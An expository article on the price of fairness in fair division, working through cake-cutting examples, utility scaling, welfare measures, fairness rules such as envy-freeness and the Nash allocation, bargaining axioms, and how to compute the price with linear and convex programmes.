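# The Price of Fairness in Allocation Problems: Definition, Worst-Case Bounds and Symmetric Utilities

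## What the price of fairness measures

The price of fairness measures how much total welfare a group gives up when it has to divide resources fairly. It belongs to the theory of fair division, the part of economics, mathematics and computer science that studies how to share things among people who want different parts of them. An agent's utility is a number for how much that agent values what it receives. The price of fairness is the largest sum of utilities that any division can produce, divided by the largest sum that a fair division can produce. A price of 1 means that a fair division can reach the largest possible sum, and a price of 2 means that the best fair division reaches half of it. Researchers have calculated the price for bandwidth in communication networks, kidney exchange, facility location and the scheduling of jobs on machines.

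Dividing a cake between two people, Alice and George, illustrates the calculation. One part of the cake is chocolate and the other is vanilla. Either part can be cut anywhere, and half of either part is worth half as much as all of it. Alice and George value the parts as follows:

| | Chocolate | Vanilla | Whole cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| George | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The total utility is largest when each part goes to the person who values it more, so Alice gets all the chocolate and George all the vanilla. Their utilities are 9 and 4, a total of 13. But George envies Alice, because he values her piece at 6 and his own at 4. Suppose he also receives a fraction *t* of the chocolate. His piece is then worth 4 + 6*t* to him and Alice's is worth 6 − 6*t*, so his envy disappears once *t* reaches 1/6. Moving chocolate to George lowers the total because Alice values it more than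 he does, so the best fair choice is to move exactly one sixth. Alice then has a utility of 7.5 and George 5, a total of 12.5.

The price of fairness for this cake is 13/12.5 = 1.04. The loss is 0.5/13, or 3.8% of the original total. Both figures reflect only the net loss, since Alice loses 1.5 and George gains 1.

### Where the idea came from

Two groups introduced the measure at about the same time, for different reasons. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis, Kanellopoulos and Kyropoulou, computer scientists in Patras, presented *The Efficiency of Fair Division* at a conference in 2009 and published the journal version in 2012. Mathematicians had devised many procedures for cutting a cake fairly since the 1940s, but the four thought this work had neglected the procedures' total utility. The usual minimum standard of efficiency is Pareto efficiency, which requires that no other allocation makes somebody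 better off and nobody worse off. The four considered this too weak, because an allocation can meet it and still fall far short of the largest possible total. For example, giving George the entire cake is Pareto efficient but produces a total of 10 when 13 was possible.

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) set out to calculate how much total utility a planner loses by choosing a fair allocation instead of the one that maximizes total utility, across a broad family of problems. Their motivating example was air traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration schedules takeoffs, landings and the use of airspace, and has to redo the schedule when the weather turns bad. The paper cites an estimate of $10 billion for the direct operating costs of delays to US passenger airlines in the twelve months to September 2008. Researchers had already worked out schedules that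 would sharply cut the total cost of delay, but most were never used. Bertsimas and colleagues attributed this to fairness, since some airlines would gain from the new schedules while others might do worse than under current practice.

Later authors differ on who introduced the price of fairness. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, say that Bertsimas and colleagues coined the term. Suksompong (2017), in *Fairly Allocating Contiguous Blocks of Indivisible Items*, says that Caragiannis and colleagues initiated the concept. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, say that both groups introduced it independently. The dates fit this last account best. According to *The Price of Equity with Binary Valuations and Few Agent Types* (2023), both groups' definitions were inspired by game theory, where the price of anarchy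 measures the welfare lost because agents act selfishly. The price of fairness instead measures the loss from requiring a planner to respect a fairness rule.

### Agents, goods and the utility set

An agent is anyone who receives a share, such as a person, an airline or a stream of data in a network. (Bertsimas and colleagues call agents "players".) A good is divisible if agents can share it in any fractions they like. An allocation specifies what fraction of each good each agent receives, and the fractions of any one good add up to at most 1. Utility is additive if an agent's total is simply the sum of what its separate shares are worth:

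$$u_i = \sum_g x_{ig}\, v_{ig}$$

where $v_{ig}$ is agent *i*'s value for the whole of good *g* and $x_{ig}$ is the fraction of it that agent *i* receives. Additivity rules out goods that are worth more together, like a left shoe and a right shoe. It covers more cakes than it may seem to, however. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Landscape for the Price of Envy-Freeness*, point out that a cake whose value varies from place to place is equivalent to a list of uniform goods, as long as the cake splits into finitely many regions within which no agent's valuation varies.

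The utilitarian optimum is an allocation with the largest possible sum of utilities. When utilities are additive, giving each good to the agent who values it most produces such an allocation, and the total is the sum of the highest values. For the cake, that is 9 + 4 = 13.

Bertsimas and colleagues state their results more abstractly, in terms of the utility set, which contains every combination of utilities that the agents can have at the same time. For two agents, it can be drawn with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and George's on the vertical. At (10, 0), Alice has the whole cake. Giving George the vanilla lowers her utility by 1 and raises his by 4, which leads to (9, 4). Giving him the chocolate as well lowers hers by 9 and raises his by 6, which leads to (0, 10). The straight lines joining these three points form the outer edge of the utility set. If some cake may go to waste,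 the set also includes everything between that edge and the axes. The utilitarian optimum is the corner at (9, 4), and the best envy-free allocation, (7.5, 5), lies one sixth of the way from that corner to (0, 10).

An agent's maximum achievable utility is the most it could get if the planner chose the allocation for that agent alone. Here it is 10 for both agents. Dividing every utility by 10 gives scaled utilities, in which each agent values the whole cake at 1. The price stays at 1.04 because both agents' utilities shrink by the same factor. When the agents' maximum utilities differ, scaling can change the price.

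A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. With divisible goods and additive utility, the utility set is always convex. If each agent gets the average of its shares of every good in two allocations, its utility is the average of its two utilities, and the same works for any other mixture. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that convexity also holds under looser assumptions, when divisible resources may go to waste and each agent's utility depends only on its own bundle, varies continuously, never falls as the bundle grows and has constant or diminishing returns. In one of their examples, two agents share two resources, and each agent's utility is the square root of the sum of its two fractions. The utility set is then a quarter of a disc, $u_1^2 + u_2^2 \le 2$, which has a curved edge instead of the straight ones in the cake example.

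The utility set is not convex when goods are indivisible. If the chocolate and the vanilla each had to go whole to one person, handing out everything would allow only the four utility combinations (10, 0), (9, 4), (1, 6) and (0, 10), with nothing in between. This matters later because the worst-case bounds of Bertsimas and colleagues hold only for convex utility sets.

### Rules for what counts as fair

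No single definition of fairness suits every problem. Most of the work on the price of fairness uses one of these five rules:

- An allocation is envy-free if no agent values another agent's bundle above its own.
- An allocation is proportional if each of the *n* agents gets at least 1/*n* of its value for everything.
- An allocation is equitable if all agents have the same scaled utility.
- The Nash allocation is the one that maximises the product of the agents' utilities.
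- The max-min allocation raises the lowest scaled utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

An allocation problem can have many envy-free allocations. The best envy-free allocation is the one with the largest sum of utilities, like the (7.5, 5) above.

When everything is allocated, envy-freeness implies proportionality. An agent without envy values each of the *n* bundles at no more than its own, so its own must be worth at least 1/*n* of the total. With two agents the reverse also holds, because an agent who values its own bundle at half the total or more cannot value the other bundle more highly. With three agents the reverse fails, as Suksompong notes, because an agent may value its own bundle at exactly a third of the total and another agent's at the remaining two thirds. Equitability neither implies these two rules nor follows from them. For example, if two people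 each receive only the part of a cake that is worthless to them, both have a utility of zero, but each envies the other.

The Nash allocation needs a warning about names. Bertsimas and colleagues call it "proportionally fair", which is a different idea from proportionality in the list above. Their term refers to percentage changes. For a convex utility set, if one moves from the Nash allocation to any other allocation and adds up every agent's percentage gain or loss, the sum is never above zero:

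$$\sum_i \frac{u_i - u_i^{\text{Nash}}}{u_i^{\text{Nash}}} \le 0$$

For Alice and George, the Nash allocation gives utilities of (7.5, 5), with a product of 37.5, compared with 36 at the utilitarian optimum. Moving from the Nash allocation to the optimum raises Alice's utility by 20% and lowers George's by 20%, so the percentage changes cancel. Giving Alice the whole cake instead raises hers by a third and lowers his by 100%. The Nash allocation is also the best envy-free one for this small cake, but the two can differ when there are more goods. The equitable and max-min allocations are both (6, 6) here, with a total of 12 compared with 12.5 for the Nash allocation, so the price of fairness depends on which fairness rule is chosen.

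### The price for one problem and for a class of problems

Write *I* for a particular problem (the agents, the goods and the values) and *F*(*I*) for the set of its allocations that satisfy fairness rule *F*. The price of fairness for that problem is

$$\text{price}_F(I) = \frac{\max_{A}\ \sum_i u_i(A)}{\max_{A \in F(I)}\ \sum_i u_i(A)}$$

Caragiannis and colleagues define the price with a maximum over all allocations *A* in the numerator and a maximum over only the fair ones in the denominator. Bertsimas and colleagues consider rules that select a single combination of utilities, such as the Nash allocation, so the maximum in the denominator has only one candidate.

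Because the denominator contains a maximum, the price describes the best fair allocation, and other fair allocations can do much worse. Suppose Alice and George each get half of each part of the cake. Neither envies the other, but each has a utility of 5, so the total is only 10. No envy-free division of the whole cake has a lower total, since envy-freeness guarantees each of them at least 5. Bei and colleagues call the ratio computed from the worst fair allocation the strong price of fairness, and for this cake it is 13/10 = 1.3. The price of 1.04 is relevant to a planner who can choose among fair allocations, while 1.3 is the best guarantee for someone who knows only that the outcome will be envy-free. Bei and colleagues compare these two ratios to the price of stability and the price of anarchy, which measure the loss at the best and worst equilibrium of a game.

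Often the values are unknown, or one wants a guarantee that holds whatever they turn out to be. The worst-case price over a class of problems $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$\text{price}_F(\mathcal{C}) = \sup_{I \in \mathcal{C}}\ \text{price}_F(I)$$

The definition uses a supremum, or least upper bound, instead of a maximum because prices may come arbitrarily close to a number that no single problem reaches. A worst-case figure is incomplete without a description of the class of problems, which usually fixes the number of agents, whether the goods are divisible, and whether utilities are scaled. For two agents with scaled utilities and divisible goods, Caragiannis and colleagues find a worst-case price of envy-freeness of 8 − 4√3, about 1.072. Alice and George's price of 1.04 is a little over halfway from 1 to that bound.

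Both formulas apply only when a fair allocation exists. With divisible goods, one always exists, because splitting every good equally among the *n* agents is envy-free and proportional, and also equitable if utilities are scaled. If two agents both want a single indivisible good, no allocation satisfies any of these three rules. Caragiannis and colleagues exclude problems with no fair allocation from the class. So does *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (2026), which also sets the price to infinity when fair allocations exist but all have a total utility of zero.

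### Ratio and relative loss

Authors use the words "price of fairness" for two different quantities. One is the ratio just defined. The other is the relative loss, the share of the highest total utility that fairness gives up:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{optimum} - \text{fair total}}{\text{optimum}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{price}}, \qquad \text{price} = \frac{1}{1 - \text{relative loss}}$$

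| Price (ratio) | Relative loss | Share of the optimum kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.04 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 1.3 | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

Bertsimas and colleagues and Cao and colleagues define the price of fairness as the relative loss, as do Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*. Caragiannis and colleagues, Bei and colleagues, and Li and colleagues define it as the ratio. Both definitions remain in use. In 2026, *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* used the ratio and *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* used the relative loss.

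A price of fairness above 1 must be a ratio, and one below 1 must be a loss. A price of exactly 1 means no loss under the first convention and total loss under the second. When Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the price can get arbitrarily close to 1 if the utility set is not convex, they mean that fairness can lose almost all of the utility. A paper's formula is a safer guide to its convention than its prose. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* describes its measure as the fraction of utility that the fair policy retains, but its formula gives the fraction lost. A ratio of 1.04 is also easy to misread as a 4% loss, which is nearly right. The same mistake with a ratio of 2 gives a loss of 100%, when the actual loss is 50%.

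Converting a percentage loss to a ratio can show that two seemingly unrelated results agree. Cao and colleagues put the loss from the Nash allocation at no more than 6.7% for two agents with equal maximum achievable utilities. As a ratio, that is 1/(1 − 0.067), or about 1.072, which Caragiannis and colleagues also obtain for envy-freeness with two agents.

The formula for converting between a ratio and a percentage loss in a single problem also works for worst-case figures. A higher ratio always means a higher loss, so the same problems are worst under both conventions. The formula does not work for averages. For example, two problems with prices of 1 and 2 have losses of 0% and 50%, which average 25%, but applying the formula to their average price of 1.5 gives 33%.

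## Choosing the utility scale, the welfare measure and the fairness rule

The price of fairness for Alice and George's cake is 1.04 when each person's utility is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, welfare is the sum of the two utilities, and a division counts as fair if neither person envies the other. Other choices are also defensible, and some give a price of 1 or a price above 5 for the same people and cake.

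### Scaled and unscaled utilities

Alice and George's utilities are scaled, because both value the whole cake at 10. They would be unscaled if Alice valued the chocolate at 90 and the vanilla at 10, instead of 9 and 1, while George's values stayed at 6 and 4. Her preferences would be the same, since she would still value the chocolate nine times as highly as the vanilla. But the vanilla would now be worth more to her than to George, so the utilitarian optimum would give her the whole cake, for a total of 100. The envy-free divisions would not change, because a person's envy depends only on that person's own values. The best of them would still give Alice five sixths of the chocolate, now worth 75 to her, and leave George with a utility of 5, for a total of 80. The price would therefore rise from 1.04 to 100/80 = 1.25.

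The next table repeats the calculation for four versions of Alice's values and three fairness rules. George's values are always 6 and 4, and the price of fairness is in brackets.

| Alice's values | Highest total | Best envy-free | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 10 | 7.17 (1.40) | 5.75 (1.74) | 6.6 (1.52) |
| 6 and 0.67 | 10 | 10 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) |
| 9 and 1 | 13 | 12.5 (1.04) | 12.5 (1.04) | 12 (1.08) |
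| 90 and 10 | 100 | 80 (1.25) | 80 (1.25) | 66 (1.52) |

Requiring envy-freeness does not lower total utility when Alice's values are 6 and 0.67, because the chocolate is then worth 6 to both people and moving it between them leaves the total unchanged. Other multipliers for Alice's values can produce any price of envy-freeness from 1 up to, but not including, 1.5.

The Nash and max-min allocations each divide the cake the same way in every row. Bertsimas and colleagues show that both are scale-invariant. Multiplying Alice's utility by ten multiplies every product of utilities by ten, so the same allocation still has the largest product, and the max-min allocation uses scaled utilities by definition. A planner can therefore pick either allocation without choosing a scale, but needs a scale to calculate how much total utility it gives up. The best envy-free allocation depends on the scale.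 In the top row it gives Alice only five ninths of the chocolate, because George's utility dominates the total.

### When the scale matters

Rescaling is harmless if the numbers only express how much an agent wants one thing compared with another, but not if they measure something real. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, give examples such as the dollar cost of flight delays and the quality-adjusted life years that a transplanted organ adds. If a kidney would give one patient ten more years and another patient two, rescaling would count both gains as 1. The price of giving the kidney to the second patient would then appear to be 1, even though eight years had been lost.

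Cash payments are another reason to keep the original units. If agents can compensate each other in cash, the same paper argues, the sum of utilities is the only admissible measure of efficiency. Suppose Alice's 90 and 10 and George's 6 and 4 are dollars. Under the best envy-free division, Alice has $75 of value and George $5. If Alice instead took the whole cake and paid George $15, she would have $85 and he would have $15. Both would be better off because they can share the larger total. The price of fairness is most useful when such payments are impossible, as they usually are for organs.

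Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the common reasons for scaling numbers that are only preferences. Scaling gives every agent an equal say, much as each voter has one vote. It also shifts attention to the fraction of its best outcome that each agent gets. It removes an easy form of manipulation, since otherwise Alice could claim the whole cake by reporting 90 and 10, though she could still lie about how much she prefers chocolate to vanilla. The last reason, which Aziz calls somewhat self-serving, is that there is little hope of proving good worst-case guarantees without scaling.

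Li and colleagues compare the two conventions for indivisible goods under a relaxed rule called EF1, which allows envy only if removing one good from the envied bundle would eliminate it. For two agents, the worst-case price is 8/7 with scaled utilities and 2 with unscaled ones. For *n* agents, it grows like √*n* with scaled utilities and like *n* with unscaled ones. A bound proved for scaled utilities is therefore of little use for a problem measured in dollars.

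Utilities can also be scaled in two ways. Caragiannis and colleagues set each agent's value for all the goods to 1, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues set each agent's maximum achievable utility to 1. The two scales agree if each agent could receive everything, but they can differ when allocations are restricted. Segal-Halevi (2016), in *Redividing the Cake*, considers land with right-angled corners that a planner must divide into rectangles. If the land has *T* inward corners, an agent's most valuable rectangle may be worth only 1/(*T* + 1) of the whole. With four such corners, an agent with its best possible plot could therefore have a utility of 0.2 on the first scale and 1 on the second.

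### The objection to adding utilities

Choosing a common scale does not show that Alice's enjoyment and George's are comparable. Adding up utilities seems to require comparing them between people, which the economist Lionel Robbins objected to in the 1930s. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists the assumption that such comparisons are possible as a feature of the utilitarian welfare function.

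A sum of scaled utilities can express a principle of equal treatment instead of a claim about how happy people are. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Dhillon and Mertens (1999) and Segal (2000) derived it from axioms without assuming comparable utilities, but they needed a meaningful lowest point for each person's scale. Segal obtained one by assuming that the endowment being divided may go entirely unallocated, so that the lowest point is receiving nothing, which suits cake-cutting problems well.

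Aziz offers a different reply. If an allocation's scaled total is within a factor *r* of the highest possible, no other allocation can give every agent at least *r* times as much, and someone more than that, because its total would exceed the highest possible. This remains true on any scale because "1.3 times as much" means the same in any units. For example, splitting both parts of the cake equally gives Alice and George 5 each, and the highest total is 1.3 times as large, so no allocation can make both of them more than 30% better off. The largest improvement they can share equally is 20%, at (6, 6).

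This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the price itself does. It shows that no division raises both utilities by more than 4% above their values at the best envy-free allocation, (7.5, 5). But that allocation is Pareto efficient, so no division can raise both at all. The 4% figure adds information only if one is willing to weigh Alice's gains against George's losses.

### Sum, minimum or product

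Work on the price of fairness usually measures welfare by the sum of utilities. The sum can be a natural total, such as the throughput of a network, but it ignores distribution, so utilities of (12, 0) and (6, 6) count as equally good. One can replace the sum in both the numerator and the denominator of the price with another measure, such as the smallest utility or the product of utilities.

*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) gives an example in which the three welfare measures lead to different allocations. Two agents share ten identical indivisible goods, each worth 1 to the first agent and 1 billion to the second. Maximising the sum gives all ten to the second agent. Maximising the smallest utility gives nine to the first agent, because the second agent gets more utility from one good than the first gets from nine.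 Maximising the product gives each agent five. With scaled utilities, the smallest utility is also largest when each agent gets five, and the sum is the same however the goods are split.

In *The Efficiency of Fair Division with Connected Pieces*, Aumann and Dombb calculate prices using the smallest scaled utility as the measure of welfare. Requiring proportionality then does not lower the maximum welfare. A proportional division gives every agent at least 1/*n*, so the division with the highest minimum does too and is therefore proportional. Requiring equitability does not lower the maximum either, even if each agent must receive a single connected piece, although this is harder to prove.

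Envy-freeness can still reduce welfare under this measure, but the price is at most *n*/2. If the highest possible minimum is at least 1/2, an allocation that achieves it gives each agent at least half the cake by its own valuation, so no agent envies another. If it is below 1/2, an envy-free division still gives each agent at least 1/*n*, so the ratio is below *n*/2. Aumann and Dombb find problems with connected pieces where the price is arbitrarily close to this bound. For Alice and George, the highest minimum is 6 and the allocation (6, 6) is envy-free, so the price is 1.

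For indivisible goods, the worst-case price of fairness can be higher when welfare is the minimum utility than when it is the sum, even though the minimum already favours the worst-off agent. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) shows that the worst-case price of EF1 grows like *n* under the minimum, compared with √*n* under the sum. For three or more agents, the Nash allocation has an infinite worst-case price under the minimum. One agent may need many goods to reach even a small utility, and a fairness rule that spreads goods evenly may give most of those goods to others.

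When welfare is measured by the product of utilities, the price of envy-freeness is exactly 1, the lowest possible value, for divisible goods and additive utilities. This is because the Nash allocation, which maximises the product, is itself envy-free. The later section on worst-case bounds explains why, using an argument from markets. *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces* (2019) credits the economist Hal Varian with showing that an allocation can always be both envy-free and Nash optimal. The price of proportionality is also 1, because envy-freeness implies proportionality.

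Requiring equitability can still lower welfare when welfare is measured by the product. Alice and George's largest product is 37.5, and the best equitable allocation has a product of 36. Segal-Halevi takes the *n*th root of the product so that the measure has the same units as a single utility, which makes the price of equitability √37.5/6, or about 1.02. Changing Alice's scale would multiply both products by the same factor, so this price, unlike the one based on the sum, does not depend on the scale.

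The result for envy-freeness assumes that agents can receive any collection of pieces. If each agent must get a single interval of the cake, the market argument no longer applies. For that case, Segal-Halevi proves that guaranteeing each agent at least a third of its proportional share has a price of at most 8.4 under the product, for any number of agents.

### The case for each fairness rule

Proportionality promises every agent at least what an equal split of every good would give it. An agent can check this using only its own bundle and values. Segal-Halevi relaxes the rule by guaranteeing each agent at least a fraction *r* of its proportional share, and shows that with divisible goods the price of fairness is at most 1/(1 − *r*) when welfare is the sum of utilities. Mixing a proportional allocation, with weight *r*, and the utilitarian optimum, with weight 1 − *r*, gives every agent at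 least *r*/*n* and achieves at least 1 − *r* of the optimal total. Guaranteeing half of a proportional share therefore reduces total utility by at most half, however many agents there are.

Envy-freeness adds a comparison between bundles. It is appealing because nobody would want to swap, and because it does not require comparing one person's happiness with another's. When all the goods are handed out, envy-freeness implies proportionality, and with two agents the two rules coincide, as the previous section showed. If the planner instead threw the cake away, nobody would envy anybody, but nobody would have a proportional share.

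Dividing a three-part cake among three people shows how the fairness rules differ when there are more than two agents. Bea values the lemon part at 20 and the cherry part at 40. Carl values only the cherry part and Dora only the nut part, each at 60. Giving Bea the lemon part, Carl the cherry part and Dora the nut part yields the highest total utility, 140.

| Rule | Bea | Carl | Dora | Total | Price |
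|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best proportional | 20 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 1.00 |
| Best envy-free, Nash | 30 | 45 | 60 | 135 | 1.04 |
| Max-min | 36 | 36 | 60 | 132 | 1.06 |
| Best equitable | 36 | 36 | 36 | 108 | 1.30 |

Proportionality doesn't reduce total welfare here, because Bea's 20 is exactly a third of her total. But she values Carl's piece at 40, and removing her envy requires giving her a quarter of the cherry part.

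Equitability gives everyone the same fraction of the value they place on the whole cake. This is attractive when people will compare outcomes, but it requires a common scale and can waste resources. Bea and Carl cannot both get above 36, so Dora must also be held to 36, and two fifths of the nut part goes to people who don't want it or to nobody.

The max-min allocation avoids this waste. It raises Bea and Carl to 36 and then gives Dora the whole nut part, since that takes nothing from the other two. The rule follows the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. In a max-min allocation, raising one person's scaled utility requires lowering that of someone whose scaled utility is no higher than theirs.

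Scaling matters in this rule because, as Nicosia and colleagues point out, maximising the smallest unscaled utility can impose large losses on others for the sake of an agent who could never gain much. If Alice's values are 90 and 10, the unscaled version gives her and George 9.375 each. George takes the vanilla and about nine tenths of the chocolate, the total falls from 100 to 18.75, and the price of fairness is 5.33. The scaled version gives Alice 60 and George 6, with a price of 1.52.

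The Nash allocation balances percentage gains against percentage losses, so it allows a comparison of people's gains without a common unit. Eckart and colleagues also describe a market interpretation of it. Suppose Alice and George have $1 each, the chocolate costs $1.20 and the vanilla costs $0.80. Alice spends everything on five sixths of the chocolate. George gets equal value per dollar from both parts, so he is willing to buy the vanilla and the remaining chocolate. The market clears at (7.5, 5), the Nash allocation.

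A planner can also choose something between these rules. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) study a family called α-fairness, in which the planner maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

or the sum of logarithms if α = 1. The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. A value of 0 gives the utilitarian optimum, 1 gives the Nash allocation, and the result approaches the max-min allocation as α grows. For Alice and George, nothing changes until α exceeds 1/2, because the optimum (9, 4) is a corner of the utility set. At α = 2, the allocation is about (6.74, 5.51), with a price of 1.06. Eckart and colleagues prove that with scaled utilities every α of at least 1 guarantees proportionality, while every smaller α fails in some problem. Only α = 1 guarantees envy-freeness for any number of agents.

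### The axioms of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky

A different way to choose a rule is to list the properties that it should have. Bertsimas and colleagues discuss five axioms for two agents, which come from the theory of bargaining:

1. Pareto optimality: no other allocation makes one agent better off without making the other worse off.
2. Symmetry: swapping the agents' names swaps their utilities and changes nothing else.
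3. Affine invariance: changing the units or the zero point of an agent's utility does not change the allocation.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.
5. Monotonicity: suppose the first agent's maximum achievable utility stays the same, and the most that the second can get at each level of the first agent's utility rises or stays the same. Then the second agent must not end up worse off.

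Under mild conditions on the utility set, no rule satisfies all five axioms. John Nash proved in 1950 that the Nash allocation is the only one that satisfies the first four. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that only one rule satisfies the first three and the fifth. It gives both agents the largest possible equal fraction of their maximum achievable utilities. The Nash allocation for *n* agents generalises the first rule, and the max-min allocation generalises the second.

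The choice between the Nash and max-min rules depends on the last two axioms. In the cake example, suppose a new regulation prevents Alice from getting more than 7.5. The Nash allocation, (7.5, 5), is still available, and the Nash rule still selects it. The max-min allocation, (6, 6), is also still available, but the max-min rule now selects (5, 6.67), because Alice's maximum has fallen and an equal fraction of each person's maximum now gives her less. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

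The Nash allocation violates monotonicity. Suppose that, on a different cake, Alice values the chocolate at 6 and the vanilla at 4, while George values them at 4 and 6. Both rules then choose (6, 6). On the original cake, Alice's maximum is still 10, and for every utility she might have, George's best possible utility is at least as high as on the different cake. Yet the Nash allocation gives George only 5, while the max-min allocation still gives him 6. This is a reason to prefer max-min if George should not lose when the opportunities improve, though someone who thinks that outcomes nobody chose should not affect the decision still has a reason to prefer Nash.

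The zero point in the third axiom must be chosen carefully. In bargaining theory, the Nash rule multiplies each agent's gain over what it would get if negotiations failed. Here each agent would get nothing, so its gain equals its utility. Suppose instead that Alice already owned something worth 10. If a planner included it in her utility without subtracting it as her starting point, the rule would give her only 2.5 from the cake and George 8.33.

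### The best fair allocation or the worst

Bei and colleagues compute the strong price from the worst fair allocation instead of the best. For Alice and George, the strong price varies much more between fairness rules than the usual price does. The table lists both prices, assuming that the planner hands out the whole cake.

| Rule | Best fair allocation | Total | Price | Worst fair allocation | Total | Strong price |
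|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free (= proportional) | (7.5, 5) | 12.5 | 1.04 | (5, 5) | 10 | 1.30 |
| Nash | (7.5, 5) | 12.5 | 1.04 | (7.5, 5) | 12.5 | 1.04 |
| Equitable | (6, 6) | 12 | 1.08 | (4, 4) | 8 | 1.63 |
| Max-min | (6, 6) | 12 | 1.08 | (6, 6) | 12 | 1.08 |

The two prices are equal for the Nash and max-min rules because each rule selects a single pair of utilities. The worst equitable division gives Alice the vanilla and a third of the chocolate, which leaves both people worse off than an equal split would.

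For envy-freeness and proportionality, the strong price equals the scaled total of the utilitarian optimum when utilities are scaled to 1 and the goods are divisible. Every fair allocation gives each of the *n* agents at least 1/*n*, for a total of at least 1, and an equal split of every good has a total of exactly 1. For Alice and George, the strong price is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The strong price can be large even when a fair allocation is optimal. If ten people each want a single, different good, giving each person that good is envy-free and optimal, so the price of fairness is 1. Splitting every good ten ways is also envy-free but has a total of 1 instead of 10, so the strong price is 10.

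With indivisible goods, the strong price of EF1 can be infinite. If two people each receive the one good that only the other wants, the allocation satisfies EF1, because removing a single good ends the envy, but the total utility is zero. Bei and colleagues find that the strong prices of the Nash and max-min allocations grow only in proportion to the number of agents. Requiring one of these allocations therefore gives a guarantee about total utility that EF1 alone does not.

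## Computing the price for a given problem

If the goods are divisible, utilities are additive and the planner knows every agent's values, a computer can quickly find both totals needed to calculate the price, even for many agents.

### The highest total

The first step is to give each good to the agent who values it most, which produces the total of 13 for Alice and George. If this allocation is already fair, the price is 1.

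If two agents share the highest value for a good, they can split it in any proportion without changing the total utility, so there are many utilitarian optima and only some may be fair. This happened in the previous section, where Alice and George both valued the chocolate at 6. Finding one unfair optimum therefore does not prove that the price of fairness is above 1.

### The best envy-free allocation

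A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves such programmes quickly. Cohler, Lai and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, wrote the search for the best envy-free allocation in this form. The variables are the fractions $x_{ig}$ of each good that each agent receives, and the values $v_{ig}$ are given:

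$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_i \sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_{ig} \le 1 \quad \text{for each good } g \\
& \sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig} \ \ge\ \sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{jg} \quad \text{for each ordered pair of agents } i \ne j \\
& x_{ig} \ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

The first set of constraints limits the supply of each good. The second prevents envy, with agent *i*'s value for its own bundle on the left and agent *i*'s value for agent *j*'s bundle on the right. The pairs are ordered because George might envy Alice even if Alice doesn't envy George. A problem with ten agents and twenty goods has 200 variables, 20 supply constraints and 90 no-envy constraints.

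Other fairness rules need only small changes. For proportionality, each agent has a single constraint, which requires its bundle to be worth at least 1/*n* of its total value. For equitability, the constraints require all scaled utilities to be equal.

With three or more agents, the best envy-free allocation may fail to be Pareto efficient. Brams, Feldman and colleagues, in *On Maxsum Fair Cake Divisions*, found an example by automated search:

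| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 51/101 | 50/101 | 0 |
| Quinn | 50/101 | 51/101 | 0 |
| Rosa | 51/111 | 10/111 | 50/111 |

The total is highest when Paul gets part 1, Quinn part 2 and Rosa part 3, but Rosa then envies Paul slightly. To remove this envy with the least loss to the total, Paul gives Quinn about 2.2% of part 1 and takes about 1.25% of part 2 in return. Rosa values part 1 much more than part 2, so this swap makes Paul's bundle less attractive to her. Paul and Quinn would both gain by trading some of these shares back, but Rosa would then envy Paul again. The total falls very little here, since the price is only about 1.0002.

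### The Nash and max-min allocations

The product of utilities is largest when the sum of their logarithms is largest, so the Nash allocation solves

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i \log u_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad u_i = \sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig},\quad \sum_i x_{ig} \le 1,\quad x_{ig} \ge 0$$

This programme is convex instead of linear. Any local optimum of a convex programme is also the best solution overall, and software can solve such programmes to any desired precision. Economists call this one the Eisenberg–Gale programme, after a 1959 paper.

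Its solution includes a price $p_g$ for each good, which makes an answer easy to check by hand. An allocation that hands out every good is the Nash allocation if $v_{ig}/u_i \le p_g$ for every agent and good, with equality wherever the agent receives some of the good. At Alice and George's utilities of (7.5, 5), the ratio for chocolate is 9/7.5 = 1.2 for Alice and 6/5 = 1.2 for George. The ratio for vanilla is 0.8 for George, who receives it, and 0.13 for Alice, who does not. The larger ratio for each good equals its market price from the previous section, $1.20 for chocolate and $0.80 for vanilla.

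When utilities are not additive, the Nash allocation is still easy to compute as long as each agent has constant or diminishing returns, but it may not be envy-free. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) prove in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* that each agent still values its own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's.

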